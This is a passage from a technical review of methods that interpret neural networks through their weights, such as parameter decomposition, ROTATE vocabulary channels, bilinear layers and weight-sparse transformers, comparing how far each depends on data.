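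Training models with few connections from the start might help. One such approach trains transformers with mostly zero weights, then extracts small circuits for particular tasks. But jacob_drori replicated this approach in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* and found evidence that the circuits do not match the models' actual computations. Parameter decomposition, which Braun and colleagues tested, offers another choice of basis. Turner and colleagues expect similar interference there, because the parts it finds also act on one another through the residual stream.

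## Splitting a network's weights into mechanisms

Parameter decomposition writes a network's weights as a sum of simple parts, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them on any one input. If these parts matched the network's mechanisms, an analyst could study them one at a time instead of sorting through millions of virtual weights. The approach follows Chughtai and Bushnaq's proposal to decompose weights directly, but it still requires data, because the parts a network needs depend on the input.

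Braun and colleagues introduced the approach in 2025 with attribution-based parameter decomposition, which they tested on the network with 100 functions and 50 neurons. Each part took as much memory as the whole network, and they estimated which parts an input needed by using attributions, which approximate a part's influence on the output. Later that year, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey published stochastic parameter decomposition, which uses much smaller parts and tests which ones an input needs by removing the others in random amounts. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) added removals chosen to do as much damage as possible and called the result adversarial parameter decomposition. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) describe it in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* as the first of these methods to decompose a full language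 model.

### What the parts have to satisfy

The method writes each weight matrix W as

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + … + Δ.

Each product UᵢVᵢᵀ is a rank-one matrix. It measures how far the incoming activations point along one direction, Vᵢ, and writes that amount along another, Uᵢ. A matrix can be split into more of these parts than it has rows or columns, so the parts can represent mechanisms in superposition. The remainder Δ is the difference between the original matrix and the sum of the parts, so including it always makes the sum exact. Training also penalizes a large Δ to keep it from containing mechanisms.

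An analyst can check all of this without data, but infinitely many such sums give the same matrix. The analyst chooses among them using the remaining requirements, which all involve inputs.

To find out which parts the model needs for a given input, Bushnaq and colleagues train a second network, the causal importance function. It takes the model's activations on a text and gives each part a causal importance g between 0 and 1 at each token. If g is 0, removing the part at that token doesn't change the model's output, and if g is 1, the part has to stay. The dimensions in the paper's appendix imply that this second network has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model it helps to decompose.

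The importance minimality loss pushes these values down. For N tokens, it is

L = (1/N) · the sum, over all tokens and all parts, of gᵖ.

If every g were 0 or 1, L would be the average number of parts that a token needs. As the exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, the amount that an importance of 0.1 adds to the sum rises from 0.01 to about 0.4, so training drives small values to zero.

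This loss alone would make every importance zero. To prevent that, the method weakens or removes parts and measures how much the output changes. It multiplies each part by

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r lies between 0 and 1. A part with g = 1 stays whole whatever r is, while a part with g = 0 can keep any share of its strength. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model's output probabilities and those of the altered model measures the damage. One loss uses random values of r. For another, an optimizer searches for the values of r that do the most damage, which is why the method is called adversarial.

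Bushnaq and colleagues explain why it isn't enough to take the simpler approach of removing all the supposedly unneeded parts at once and checking that the output stays the same. Two parts might push the output in opposite directions, so that removing both changes nothing but removing either one does. Worse, a decomposition could work like a lookup table. For each training text, one could invent a part that produces the model's output on that text by itself, then add one more part to make the total equal the weights. Each text would need only one part, and the parts would sum exactly to the weights, but they would have nothing to do with how the model works. Such a decomposition fails if the test can leave the parts for other texts switched on in any combination, because they then disturb the output.

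A further loss discourages parts that combine unrelated mechanisms. In some decompositions, Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of parts that took part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the activations pointed strongly along V or strongly against it. The minimality loss doesn't discourage this, since the combined part replaces two parts that the model rarely needs together. They therefore added a frequency minimality loss,

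L = (1/N) · the sum, over all tokens and all parts, of gᵖ · log₂(1 + F),

where F is the sum of gᵖ for that part over all N tokens. For example, suppose two mechanisms each matter on 250 of 1,000 tokens, and never on the same one. A combined part costs 0.5 · log₂ 501, or about 4.5, while two separate parts cost 0.5 · log₂ 251, or about 4.0. The loss favours separating them.

| Requirement | What one needs to check it |
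|---|---|
| The parts and the remainder add up to the weights | Weights |
| Each part has rank one | Weights |
| The remainder is small | Weights |
| The model needs few parts on each input | Inputs and the model's activations |
| Weakening the other parts leaves the output unchanged | Inputs and the model's outputs |
| No part combines mechanisms that matter on different inputs | Inputs, and how often each part matters on them |

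### How the inputs can change the preferred split

A small made-up example shows how much the data can matter. Suppose a weight matrix simply copies two features, x₁ and x₂, to the next layer. There are at least two ways to write it as a sum of two rank-one parts:

- **By feature:** one part copies x₁ and the other copies x₂.
- **By mean and difference:** one part writes the mean of x₁ and x₂ to both outputs. The other adds half of x₁ − x₂ to the first output and subtracts it from the second.

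Both splits add up to the same matrix with no remainder. The table gives the average number of parts an input needs on three datasets. In all three, each feature is active on half the inputs.

| How the features occur | Split by feature | Split by mean and difference |
|---|---|---|
| Never together | 1 | 2 |
| Always together, with equal strengths | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always together, with unrelated strengths | 1 | 1 |

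When the features always occur together at equal strength, their difference is zero, so the split by mean and difference needs only the mean, while the split by feature needs both parts. The first split then has the lower minimality loss. When the features never occur together, the split by feature has the lower loss. The weights and the sparsity are the same in both cases, so only the co-occurrence statistics determine which split has the lower loss.

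Someone who thinks the structure is in the weights could object that the features x₁ and x₂ are separate mechanisms if the later layers read them separately, however often they occur together. Chughtai and Bushnaq proposed this standard for features, and one can apply it to weights without data. But parameter decomposition doesn't apply it directly. On the dataset where the features always have equal strength, the part that writes their mean gives the later layers exactly the right numbers, so it passes every removal test even if those layers read the features separately.

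### Results on a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text and code. They left out the matrices that convert tokens to activations and back, and allowed up to 38,912 parts across the other 24 matrices. The decomposition used 9,972 parts, of which the model needed an average of 205 (about 2%) at each token.

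The original model's loss is 2.71 nats per token. Using all the parts at full strength and leaving out the remainder raises it only to 2.72, so the parts account for almost all of the model's performance. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the parts with an importance above zero, the loss rose to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training compute. The short description of each token therefore loses a substantial part of what the model learned.

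In the harder, adversarial tests, an optimizer searched for the most damaging way to weaken the supposedly unneeded parts, applying the same choices to all 128 texts in a batch.

| Steps of adversarial search | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, setting all the model's weight matrices to zero gives a divergence of about 67. The decomposition is therefore somewhat robust to a short search but not at all to a long one. Bushnaq and colleagues think a better method could be much more robust, but because of superposition they don't aim for complete robustness.

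In a network with circuits in superposition, each inactive circuit still adds a little noise. Suppose 1,000 inactive circuits each add an error of the same small size, with a random sign. Most of the errors cancel, leaving a total of about 32 times that size. An unrestricted search could remove the circuits with negative errors and keep the rest, which would raise the total to about 500 times that size. This would change the output, although we wouldn't want to count all these circuits as part of the computation. Requiring the search to remove the same circuits for every text in a batch makes this harder, because the signs of the errors vary between texts.

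Bushnaq and colleagues have not settled how much robustness is enough. They suggest that a decomposition should withstand the removals its user might realistically want to make, on the inputs that user cares about. The standard for a correct decomposition therefore depends partly on how it will be used.

One prompt shows why they kept the adversarial test despite this difficulty. After "The princess lost", the model gives " her" a probability of 0.586. A search without adversarial removals found six parts that raise this to 0.895 on their own. They form two pathways that are easy to read: one carries the information that a princess is female, and the other detects the verb. But when an optimizer chose how strongly to leave the other parts on, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that included adversarial removals kept 150 parts, and the probability under attack was 0.443. The six parts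 produce " her" on their own, but they leave out the parts that keep other computations from producing different words.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared their method with transcoders by replacing all four of the model's neuron layers with either the parts it found or a transcoder's features. For the same number of active items, the parts increased the loss less than the features did, under all three ways of counting items. However, they had trained the parts to reproduce the model's final output and the transcoders to reproduce each layer's activations. When they trained and tested the methods on matching objectives, the advantage disappeared, although their method did better than transcoders when tested on objectives it had not been trained on.

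### What the parts make readable

Once Bushnaq and colleagues had the parts, they could work out some interactions almost entirely from the weights. An attention layer compares a token's query with the keys of earlier tokens. From the weights, they could calculate how strongly any query part interacts with any key part, at any distance between tokens. The sign of the interaction also depends on whether each part's activation is usually positive or negative. The weights don't determine this, because reversing the signs of both U and V leaves a rank-one part unchanged, so Bushnaq and colleagues took this one statistic from data.

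The calculation showed that a query part and a key part interact strongly over short distances in several of the layer's attention heads, which suggested that together they direct attention to recent tokens. Removing the query part confirmed this, since attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. The analyst could read this interaction off the weights, which had been much harder with the one-layer model's virtual weights, but finding the parts had required a great deal of data.

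Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand. They chose a part that responds to the eyes of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly responds to colons elsewhere. They replaced the direction it writes to with one that raises the score of "o", and the model then completed emoticons as surprised faces. The *Paper Summary* from Goodfire, the company where most of the work took place, presents the edit as a demonstration that the method identifies real computational machinery.

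The edit is weaker evidence than that suggests. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues fine-tuned the same matrix by adding a small trained matrix to it, a standard technique. With 947 examples, fine-tuning gave a better balance between the intended change and unwanted changes than the edit did. With 10 examples, it was better than the edit on the text around emoticons but worse on text in general. They also say they picked the task because the model seemed to have a few parts devoted to it. The edit shows that one part does roughly what its description predicts, but not that the whole decomposition is right.

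### Choosing the data

Bushnaq and colleagues argue for decomposing weights partly because activation-based methods make it hard to predict how a model's algorithm will perform on a different distribution. Their main measurements use the same kind of text they trained the decomposition on, so they don't test whether parameter decomposition does better. A direct test would keep the parts fixed, run the model on a different kind of text and repeat the removals. The split might no longer be sparse, or it might still be good but the causal importance function could incorrectly estimate which parts the model needs for the new text.

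Vigouroux and Sharkey come closest to such a test with targeted parameter decomposition, which looks only for the mechanisms a model uses on chosen data. If the ordinary method ran on that narrow dataset alone, the activations would cover only some directions, and the parts could do anything in the others. The targeted method therefore trains on two streams of text. On the chosen text, a few rank-one parts must reproduce the output while an optimizer weakens the remainder Δ and the unneeded parts. On general text, Δ stays at full strength and takes over every mechanism that the chosen text doesn't use.

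Vigouroux and Sharkey used this to extract the mechanisms for CSS, the language that styles web pages, from the same 67-million-parameter model. They found 1,638 parts, using about 7% of the computation that the full decomposition had required. A model made only of these parts stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6, but the divergence was 2 or more on English and on other programming languages. This was intended, since the method had moved the other mechanisms into Δ. The result shows that the parts are specific to the chosen data, but not that a decomposition made on one kind of text holds on another.

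A second experiment tested whether individual parts behave as expected outside the chosen text. In a 12-layer model, Vigouroux and Sharkey targeted two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers usually complete with "np" and "pd". They swapped the directions that two pairs of parts specific to these prompts write to. The model then completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", including inside ordinary code, and its predictions for most tokens in general text barely changed. Training had never involved such a swap, so this is better evidence of real mechanisms than reconstructing the output. However, Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge that short memorized phrases are an easy case.

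### A search tool or part of the definition

In these methods, data might only help find mechanisms that are in the weights anyway, or it might help define what counts as a mechanism. In the second case, a different dataset could make a different split correct.

Several results favour the search-tool reading. Bushnaq and colleagues write that they are "letting the network itself tell us what the form of its computation is". When they varied the number of parts available from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 (counted slightly differently from the figure above). With transcoders, the number of features in use grew roughly in step with the number available. Vigouroux and Sharkey also applied the targeted method to only three inputs of the network with 100 functions. It recovered the same three mechanisms that a decomposition on all the data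 finds, so in this case the choice of data affected how many mechanisms the method found but not what they were.

Other results fit that reading less well. When Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the language model twice on the same data, from different random starting points, the best-matching parts had average cosine similarities of only about 0.5, where 1 would mean identical directions. Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the method can divide a mechanism with rank above one into rank-one parts in many equally good ways. But it still means that at least some individual parts aren't uniquely determined by the weights.

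The choice of data can also change the parts. On the numpy and pandas prompts, the targeted method found 77 parts in the four-layer model, while the full decomposition uses 1,708 parts on the same two prompts. Vigouroux and Sharkey explain that parts can merge when they are always active together, at constant strengths, on the chosen data. The copying example predicts this for features that always occur together. Vigouroux and Sharkey advise choosing data that separates the mechanisms of interest, which assumes that the analyst already has some idea of them.

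In one toy network, the way the weights split into parts depends on which inputs are used. The network compresses five sparse features into two dimensions, passes them through an identity matrix (one that leaves its input unchanged) and reads them out again. Vigouroux and Sharkey report that a decomposition on all the data splits the identity matrix into two parts, both always active. When they targeted a single feature, they found one part that maps that feature's direction to itself, and put the rest of the matrix into Δ. If the five directions formed a regular pentagon, and targeting each feature in turn gave a similar part, the five parts would add up to 2.5 times the identity matrix. They therefore couldn't together be a decomposition of it, even though each would fairly describe what the matrix does to one feature.

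Stefan Heimersheim, a co-author of the first parameter decomposition paper, has raised a related doubt about the whole approach, which is whether weights divide linearly, meaning into parts that add up to the original, when mechanisms share neurons. In the hand-built network for logical ANDs, for example, each neuron takes about 50 features as input, each with weight 1, so the weight from feature a serves about 49 different ANDs. If every AND had a part containing the full weight from a, those parts would add up to 49 instead of 1. If the weight were divided equally, each AND would get 1/49, and the part for a AND b could supply only 2/49 when both features are present, too little to overcome the neuron's bias of −1.

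One can still divide these input weights by feature, with one part for what the neurons read from each feature. The parts sum to the original weights, and keeping only those for a and b gives the right answer when no other features are present. But no part is the mechanism for a particular AND. Linear division works here only if the analyst accepts units smaller than the functions the network computes and has another way to describe how those units combine.

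Parameter decomposition finds one part per input feature in the network with 100 functions, even though those functions share neurons. But Bhagat and colleagues showed that this network probably doesn't compute in superposition, so the result is weak evidence about networks that do, and it does little to answer Heimersheim's doubt.

Superposition makes it difficult to remove the dependence on a particular dataset by defining mechanisms over all possible inputs, as a defender of the search-tool reading might try to do. When many features are active at once, the network needs most of its parts, and minimality no longer favours one split over another. In the copying example, both splits need both of their parts on almost every pair of numbers. The definition works only on inputs where few mechanisms are active.

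In current methods, then, data helps define the decomposition as well as find it. If an analyst already knew the features, a rule such as "at most three features are active, in any combination" could specify suitable inputs without a sample of those the network receives in use. That would be enough for the toy networks. In a language model, the features are part of what the decomposition is supposed to find, so researchers use ordinary text instead, and how often features occur together in that text affects which parts they get.

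## Methods that read weights without running the network

Parameter decomposition relies on ordinary text because nobody has a list of a language model's features. Other methods avoid relying on text by taking a list of features or labels from somewhere else. In a small network, each feature may have its own labelled input. A language model's vocabulary can serve as a list of labels, and researchers can compare words with the internal directions of an image model trained on captions. Some researchers have instead changed networks to make their weights easier to read.

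### Recovering a logical formula from weights

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025), Adler, Alistarh and Shavit trained small networks on logical formulas to see whether training produces the kind of design that Adler and Shavit had proved to work for ANDs. In that design, each AND has a code, a set of neurons that all receive positive weights from both of the AND's inputs. Codes for different ANDs can share neurons.

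One of their networks has 16 inputs, 16 neurons and one output. The inputs form eight pairs, and the output should be true if both members of at least one pair are present. From the signs of the trained weights, Adler and colleagues read off a code for each pair. These are three of them:

| Pair | Neurons in its code |
|---|---|
| x₃ and x₁₁ | 0, 4, 6, 10, 12, 15 |
| x₉ and x₁₃ | 0, 6, 8, 14 |
| x₅ and x₁₂ | 6, 8, 9, 10, 15 |

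A simplified network with only these three pairs shows how the codes work. Its neurons have weights of 1 inside each code, weights of 0 elsewhere and biases of −1, and an output neuron adds up their outputs. If only x₃ and x₁₁ are present, all six neurons in their code output 1, so the total is 6. The other two pairs give totals of 4 and 5. If the two inputs come from different pairs, such as x₃ and x₅, only neurons 6, 10 and 15 respond, for a total of 3. With two inputs present, a threshold of 3.5 therefore always gives the right answer.

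It can fail when three inputs are present. With x₃, x₅ and x₉, no pair is complete, but neuron 6 outputs 2 and neurons 0, 8, 10 and 15 each output 1. The total is 6, the same as for a complete pair.

The trained network can reduce such errors using neurons with negative output weights. The two members of a pair tend to have opposite weights to these neurons, so their effects largely cancel when both are present, but one member alone can activate the neuron and lower the output.

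Members of a pair therefore have weights of similar size to most neurons, with either the same sign or opposite signs. Adler and colleagues used this to recover the formula by taking the absolute values of the first-layer weights and matching each input with the one whose values correlated most closely with its own. They tested the procedure on networks of several sizes, with ten random formulas for each setting. It almost always recovered the whole formula if the network had seen enough training examples to do well on new ones.

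The procedure uses no inputs or activations, but it assumes that the formula consists of two-input ANDs joined by OR, with each input in exactly one AND.

Another network trained by Adler and colleagues shows how knowledge of the data can still matter. It was trained on a formula that is true when at least one input in each pair is present. The network learned an equivalent rule, which is to answer "false" if both inputs in any pair are absent. A neuron that detects two absent inputs should have a positive bias, but some of these neurons had negative biases. Adler and colleagues explain that other inputs usually compensate, because each input was present in 75% of the training examples. An analyst who didn't know how often inputs were present could find the pairs but might conclude that some of the neurons don't work.

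They also tested codes on a simple pattern-recognition task, in which a network with 128 inputs and 128 neurons has to detect four consecutive ones. They extracted a code for each possible position from the weights, then built a decoder that compares these codes with the neurons' activations. Over 50 training runs, the decoder gave false positives on 6.8% of the inputs without a match and missed 7.7% of those with one, compared with 0.7% and 1.7% for the network itself. The decoder also found the exact set of matching positions for 82.6% of inputs, although the network had only learned to detect whether there was a match. The decoder still requires activations, even though the codes come from the weights alone. Its threshold also depends on a window of eight positions, which suits these inputs because all their ones lie within such a window.

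These networks share neurons between functions, though sharing is mostly unnecessary. The first example computes eight ANDs with 16 neurons, so each AND could have had its own neuron. Adler and colleagues suggest that training produces shared codes because there are many more ways to arrange them than to give each function separate neurons.

In further experiments with four-input ANDs, errors began to accumulate when the number of ANDs reached about the number of neurons. A counting argument explains this. Suppose there are j neurons, ℓ inputs and k ANDs. About half the neurons have positive output weights, and about half of their input weights are positive, which gives jℓ/4 positive weights for building codes. Each neuron in a code uses four of them, so the average code has about

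jℓ / (16k)

neurons. With 32 neurons, 32 inputs and 32 ANDs, this is two. Errors started to appear once the average fell below about 1.5 to 2. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that they don't really achieve superposition in these experiments, though networks with smaller ANDs could handle many more of them.

Deeper networks are harder to read from their weights, because a later layer doesn't receive one labelled input per feature. If a known matrix mixes the inputs before the first layer, multiplying the first-layer weights by that matrix makes the codes visible again. For later layers, an analyst must first work out which features the previous layer computes and how it represents them. Adler and colleagues outline a layer-by-layer procedure but leave this step as an open problem. They suggest that a sparse autoencoder could supply the missing features, but this would require data.

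### Using the vocabulary as a dictionary

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) uses a language model's vocabulary as a ready-made set of labels to separate the concepts mixed together in a single neuron. The method, ROTATE, starts by multiplying a neuron's weight vector w by the matrix that turns activations into logits. This gives a score for every token.

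If a neuron corresponds to one clear concept, a few related tokens should have extreme scores and the rest should have scores near the average. Kurtosis measures this. It is the average fourth power of the scores' distance from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. If 10 out of 10,000 tokens score 1 and the others score 0, the kurtosis is about 998.

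Avrahamy and colleagues checked this idea on neurons that earlier research had linked to single concepts. The median kurtosis of these neurons was at the 90th percentile of randomly chosen neurons in one model and the 95th in another.

Most neurons mix several concepts, so ROTATE looks for a nearby vector v of the same length that has higher kurtosis. It minimizes

−λ · log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores) + 1 − cos(w, v),

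where cos(w, v) is the cosine similarity between the two vectors and λ sets the balance between the two aims. After finding a vector, the method hides the tokens that contributed most to its kurtosis and searches again, 50 times in all. Avrahamy and colleagues call the resulting vectors vocabulary channels.

The method was tested on 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. A language model wrote a description of each channel, then produced texts that matched the description and texts that didn't. A channel passed if the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more than the others. Depending on the layer, 46% to 71% of channels passed. The pass rate was 33% to 49% for sparse autoencoder features chosen because they pointed in similar directions to the neuron's weights, and 17% to 25% for a random baseline. Two simpler ways of splitting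 the weights performed no better than chance on Gemma, so access to the weights is not enough by itself.

Removing a channel from a neuron's input weights also brought the neuron's activation close to zero on texts assigned to that channel, while removing other channels had little effect. But this test somewhat favours the method, because Avrahamy and colleagues assigned each text to the channel v with the largest x·v, where x is the activation vector the neuron reads. Removing v from the input weights w changes the neuron's input by (w·v)(x·v), so removing the assigned channel was likely to have the largest effect anyway.

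They also prompted the model to describe a neuron's output weights. Removing a channel made that channel's tokens 87% to 90% less frequent in the answers, while removing a different channel made them somewhat more frequent on average.

Reading weights can also reveal behaviour missed by the usual approach, which describes a neuron from the texts that activate it most strongly. Avrahamy and colleagues compared channel-based descriptions from their method, ROTATE, with a strong set of the usual descriptions on texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation. A language model judge chose the ROTATE descriptions in 63% to 69% of comparisons. The advantage was smaller on the strongest activations, where a second method that used both texts and tokens nearly tied with ROTATE.

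The method finds channels without using text, but it needs text to name and test them. A language model described each channel using the channel's top 50 tokens and the texts that activated it most, drawn from a collection of two million tokens. The method also depends on the vocabulary being a good set of labels. Avrahamy and colleagues chose layers whose weights were well aligned with the vocabulary, and a feature without characteristic tokens would be hard to find by maximizing kurtosis.

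### Reading the features of a sparse autoencoder

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, rely on existing sparse autoencoders to separate features. Each autoencoder feature has one direction for reading from the residual stream and another for writing to it. Multiplying the reading direction by the model's token embeddings shows which tokens tend to activate the feature. Multiplying the writing direction by the output matrix shows which tokens the feature promotes. For example, one feature in Gemma-2-9B promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled".

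Liu and Deng count a feature as semantic if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings and its scores are concentrated on few tokens. On average across layers, about 24% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B met all three criteria on the output side. These percentages depend on thresholds that Liu and Deng set at the median values of one layer, so they are better for comparing layers than for estimating how many features are understandable. An independent language model's judgments agreed well with the classification, with an average Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, at most 1) of 0.83.

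In the first layers of Llama-3.1-8B, almost no features promoted a coherent group of tokens, but many recognized one. By the last layer, over half promoted a coherent group. An analyst who looked only at outputs would therefore miss what many early features do. For features that aren't closely tied to tokens, Liu and Deng also calculate each feature's effect on the queries and keys of the next attention layer.

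To test their reading of the outputs, they removed semantic features while the model was running and measured the effect on the logit of each feature's top token. They compared each semantic feature with a non-semantic one from the same layer that was active at the same place. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. The median effect was between 0.8 and 7.1 for semantic features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the comparison features.

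Liu and Deng's test confirms that the features influence the predicted tokens, but it would not filter out interference. The interference weight from "IN" to "utions" in the one-layer model also changes a logit, and the test doesn't measure whether such a change affects the model's probabilities or improves its predictions.

The analysis needs no new texts until the removal test, but it relies on autoencoders that learned their features from recorded activations. If those features depend on the autoencoders' training data, so does everything an analyst later reads from the weights.

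### Matching the parts of CLIP with words

CLIP consists of an image network and a text network that map their inputs into a shared space, where pictures lie near suitable captions. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen et al., 2026) uses this space to label parts of the image network without running it on any images.

They examined its attention heads, which move information between parts of the picture. Multiplying two of a head's weight matrices gives a single matrix that determines what it reads and what it writes when it attends somewhere. Gentile and colleagues split this matrix by singular value decomposition:

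W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term reads along one direction, uᵢ, and writes along another, vᵢ, with strength σᵢ. The reading directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the writing directions.

CLIP's text network can turn any phrase into a point in the shared space, so Gentile and colleagues approximated each direction as a sum of the points for a few phrases from a large pool. The phrases for one direction included "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds", and those for another included "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". The last four layers of the model they studied have 64 heads in total, with 64 directions each, which gives 4,096 descriptions of what heads can write.

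These descriptions are coherent partly because the algorithm favors phrases similar to those it has already chosen. Editing the model is a more independent test. Gentile and colleagues report that strengthening or weakening individual directions suppressed unwanted concepts and improved classification without retraining.

Superposition is a problem for this method because a singular value decomposition can't return more directions than the matrix has dimensions. For example, if a head copied five features arranged in a regular pentagon, its matrix would be a multiple of the identity. Any two directions at right angles would be equally valid singular vectors, so the decomposition wouldn't identify the original five. A sum of several phrases can describe a mixed direction, but it doesn't show whether the phrases belong to one feature or to several that share the space.

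The method needs no images, but it has to run the text network on a pool of phrases. It also describes only what a head can write. What the head writes for a given image depends on where it attends, which in turn depends on the image.

### Layers that multiply instead of using a ReLU

The formula for an ordinary layer depends on which of its ReLUs are active. With n neurons, there can be up to 2ⁿ combinations, each with its own linear rule. A bilinear layer avoids this. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of the inputs and multiplies them, so every output is

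y = the sum, over all pairs of inputs i and j, of Bᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ.

The coefficients Bᵢⱼ come directly from the weights, and the formula is exact for every input. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues studied such layers in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Eigendecomposition rewrites the formula as a weighted sum of squares and, according to Avrahamy and colleagues' summary of the result, can split the weights into interpretable components.

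Bilinear layers are well suited to logical ANDs. If x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, their product is exactly x₁ AND x₂. But neurons can still share functions. Suppose one neuron multiplies x₁ + x₃ by x₂ + x₄. Its output is

x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₁x₄ + x₂x₃.

If the network needs only the first two products, the other two are interference. An analyst can read all four from the weights, but the weights of this neuron don't show which products are wanted or how often the unwanted ones occur. The eigendecomposition doesn't separate them either. It gives

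¼(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄)²,

and neither square corresponds to one of the two ANDs.

The weights of a bilinear layer give the exact interactions between its inputs, but researchers still have to find the features. Stacking layers also makes the formula longer, since two layers produce products of up to four inputs. Most existing language models use other nonlinear steps, and approximating those with products requires choosing which inputs the approximation should be accurate on.

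### Training with few connections

A more radical approach is to make most of a model's weights zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few input and output connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a feature over many neurons.

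Gao and colleagues used 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, to look for circuits in these models. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it with all other activations fixed at their averages over the training distribution. At equal task loss, the circuits had about 16 times fewer connections than circuits in an ordinary model equally good at predicting code.

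The circuit for closing strings has only nine connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts.

The four main components of this circuit have 41 connections, of which the circuit uses nine. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that an analyst could understand the circuit without examples of the task. However, they found it by pruning on such examples, so they have not yet shown this.

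Another circuit determines whether a list is nested inside another by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets, and the complete model did make this mistake. They had used data to find the circuit, but understanding how it worked let them predict the model's behavior on inputs outside the task examples.

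Gao and colleagues expect that such models will probably never match the most capable ones, because they are very inefficient to train and run. Keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights also remains difficult. A post by a member of the team, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, describes weight sparsity as a simple way to ensure there are no interference weights, but "at a terrible cost". Removing weights from a finished model may not have the same benefit. According to the full title of *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), pruning a vision transformer makes its weights, but not its computation, more modular.

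### Whether a small circuit is the right one

A small circuit can perform a task even if the complete model doesn't use that circuit for it. The replication by jacob_drori suggests this happens in weight-sparse models. If so, a short list of connections could correctly describe the pruned model but be misleading about the original.

Gao and colleagues found that keeping only the circuit preserved performance on the task, and that removing only the circuit severely damaged it. But both tests replace the activations of the removed parts with averages, which hides any variation in those parts. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits aren't fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that doesn't rely on averages alone.

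*Sparse Transformer* (2026) illustrates why it matters to test whether a circuit is both sufficient and necessary for a prediction. It reports results for circuits of 20 neurons on 16 prompts in the style of children's stories. Fourteen of the circuits reproduced at least 95% of the model's probability for the target word, but removing the circuit reduced that probability at least fivefold in only 11 cases. For some prompts, the model had other pathways to the same word, so a circuit could be sufficient for the prediction without being its only cause.

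### Explaining one weight at a time

If sparse models are easier to read, we should be able to say what some of their individual weights do. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. Their method requires data, since it runs the model on a large collection of text with and without each weight. A language model then examines where the weight made the most difference and writes a short rule for when it matters, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

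To score a rule, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim remove the weight everywhere except where the rule applies:

recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L₀) / (L_removed − L₀).

Here L₀ is the original loss, L_removed is the loss without the weight, and L_rule is the loss when the weight is present only where the rule applies. The inverse is the same quantity calculated for the places where the rule doesn't apply. A good rule has high recovery and a low inverse. For example, suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only where the rule applies leaves an increase of 0.0002, recovery is 0.8. If restoring it everywhere else instead leaves an increase of 0.0009, the inverse is 0.1.

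A weight counts as interpretable if its rule has a recovery of at least 0.75, has an inverse of at most 0.25, and applies to no more than half of all tokens. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested each rule on new text, first on one sample and then on ten.

| Model | Nonzero weights that passed on one new sample | Nonzero weights that passed reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model from Gao and colleagues | 35.3% | 15.0% |
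| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

A conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, in line with the less strict column. Either way, the sparse models did much better. Their scores were also more stable. Real differences between weights accounted for about 85% to 90% of the variation in scores in the sparse models, compared with 47% in Pythia, and the choice of text sample accounted for the rest.

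Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the stricter test. Some of them may have a clear purpose that the rules can't express, because the rules mostly describe a token and its immediate neighbours. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that most weights in sparse models have explanations if one counts the zeros. This is true, but about 99% of the code model's weights are zero, and an analyst can see from the weights alone that these do nothing.

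The rules also explain only when a weight matters, not what it computes. All the test samples came from the same distribution as the text used to write the rules, so the results don't show whether the rules would hold on other inputs.

### Which question each method answers

The methods answer different questions, and several avoid superposition or leave it to another tool.

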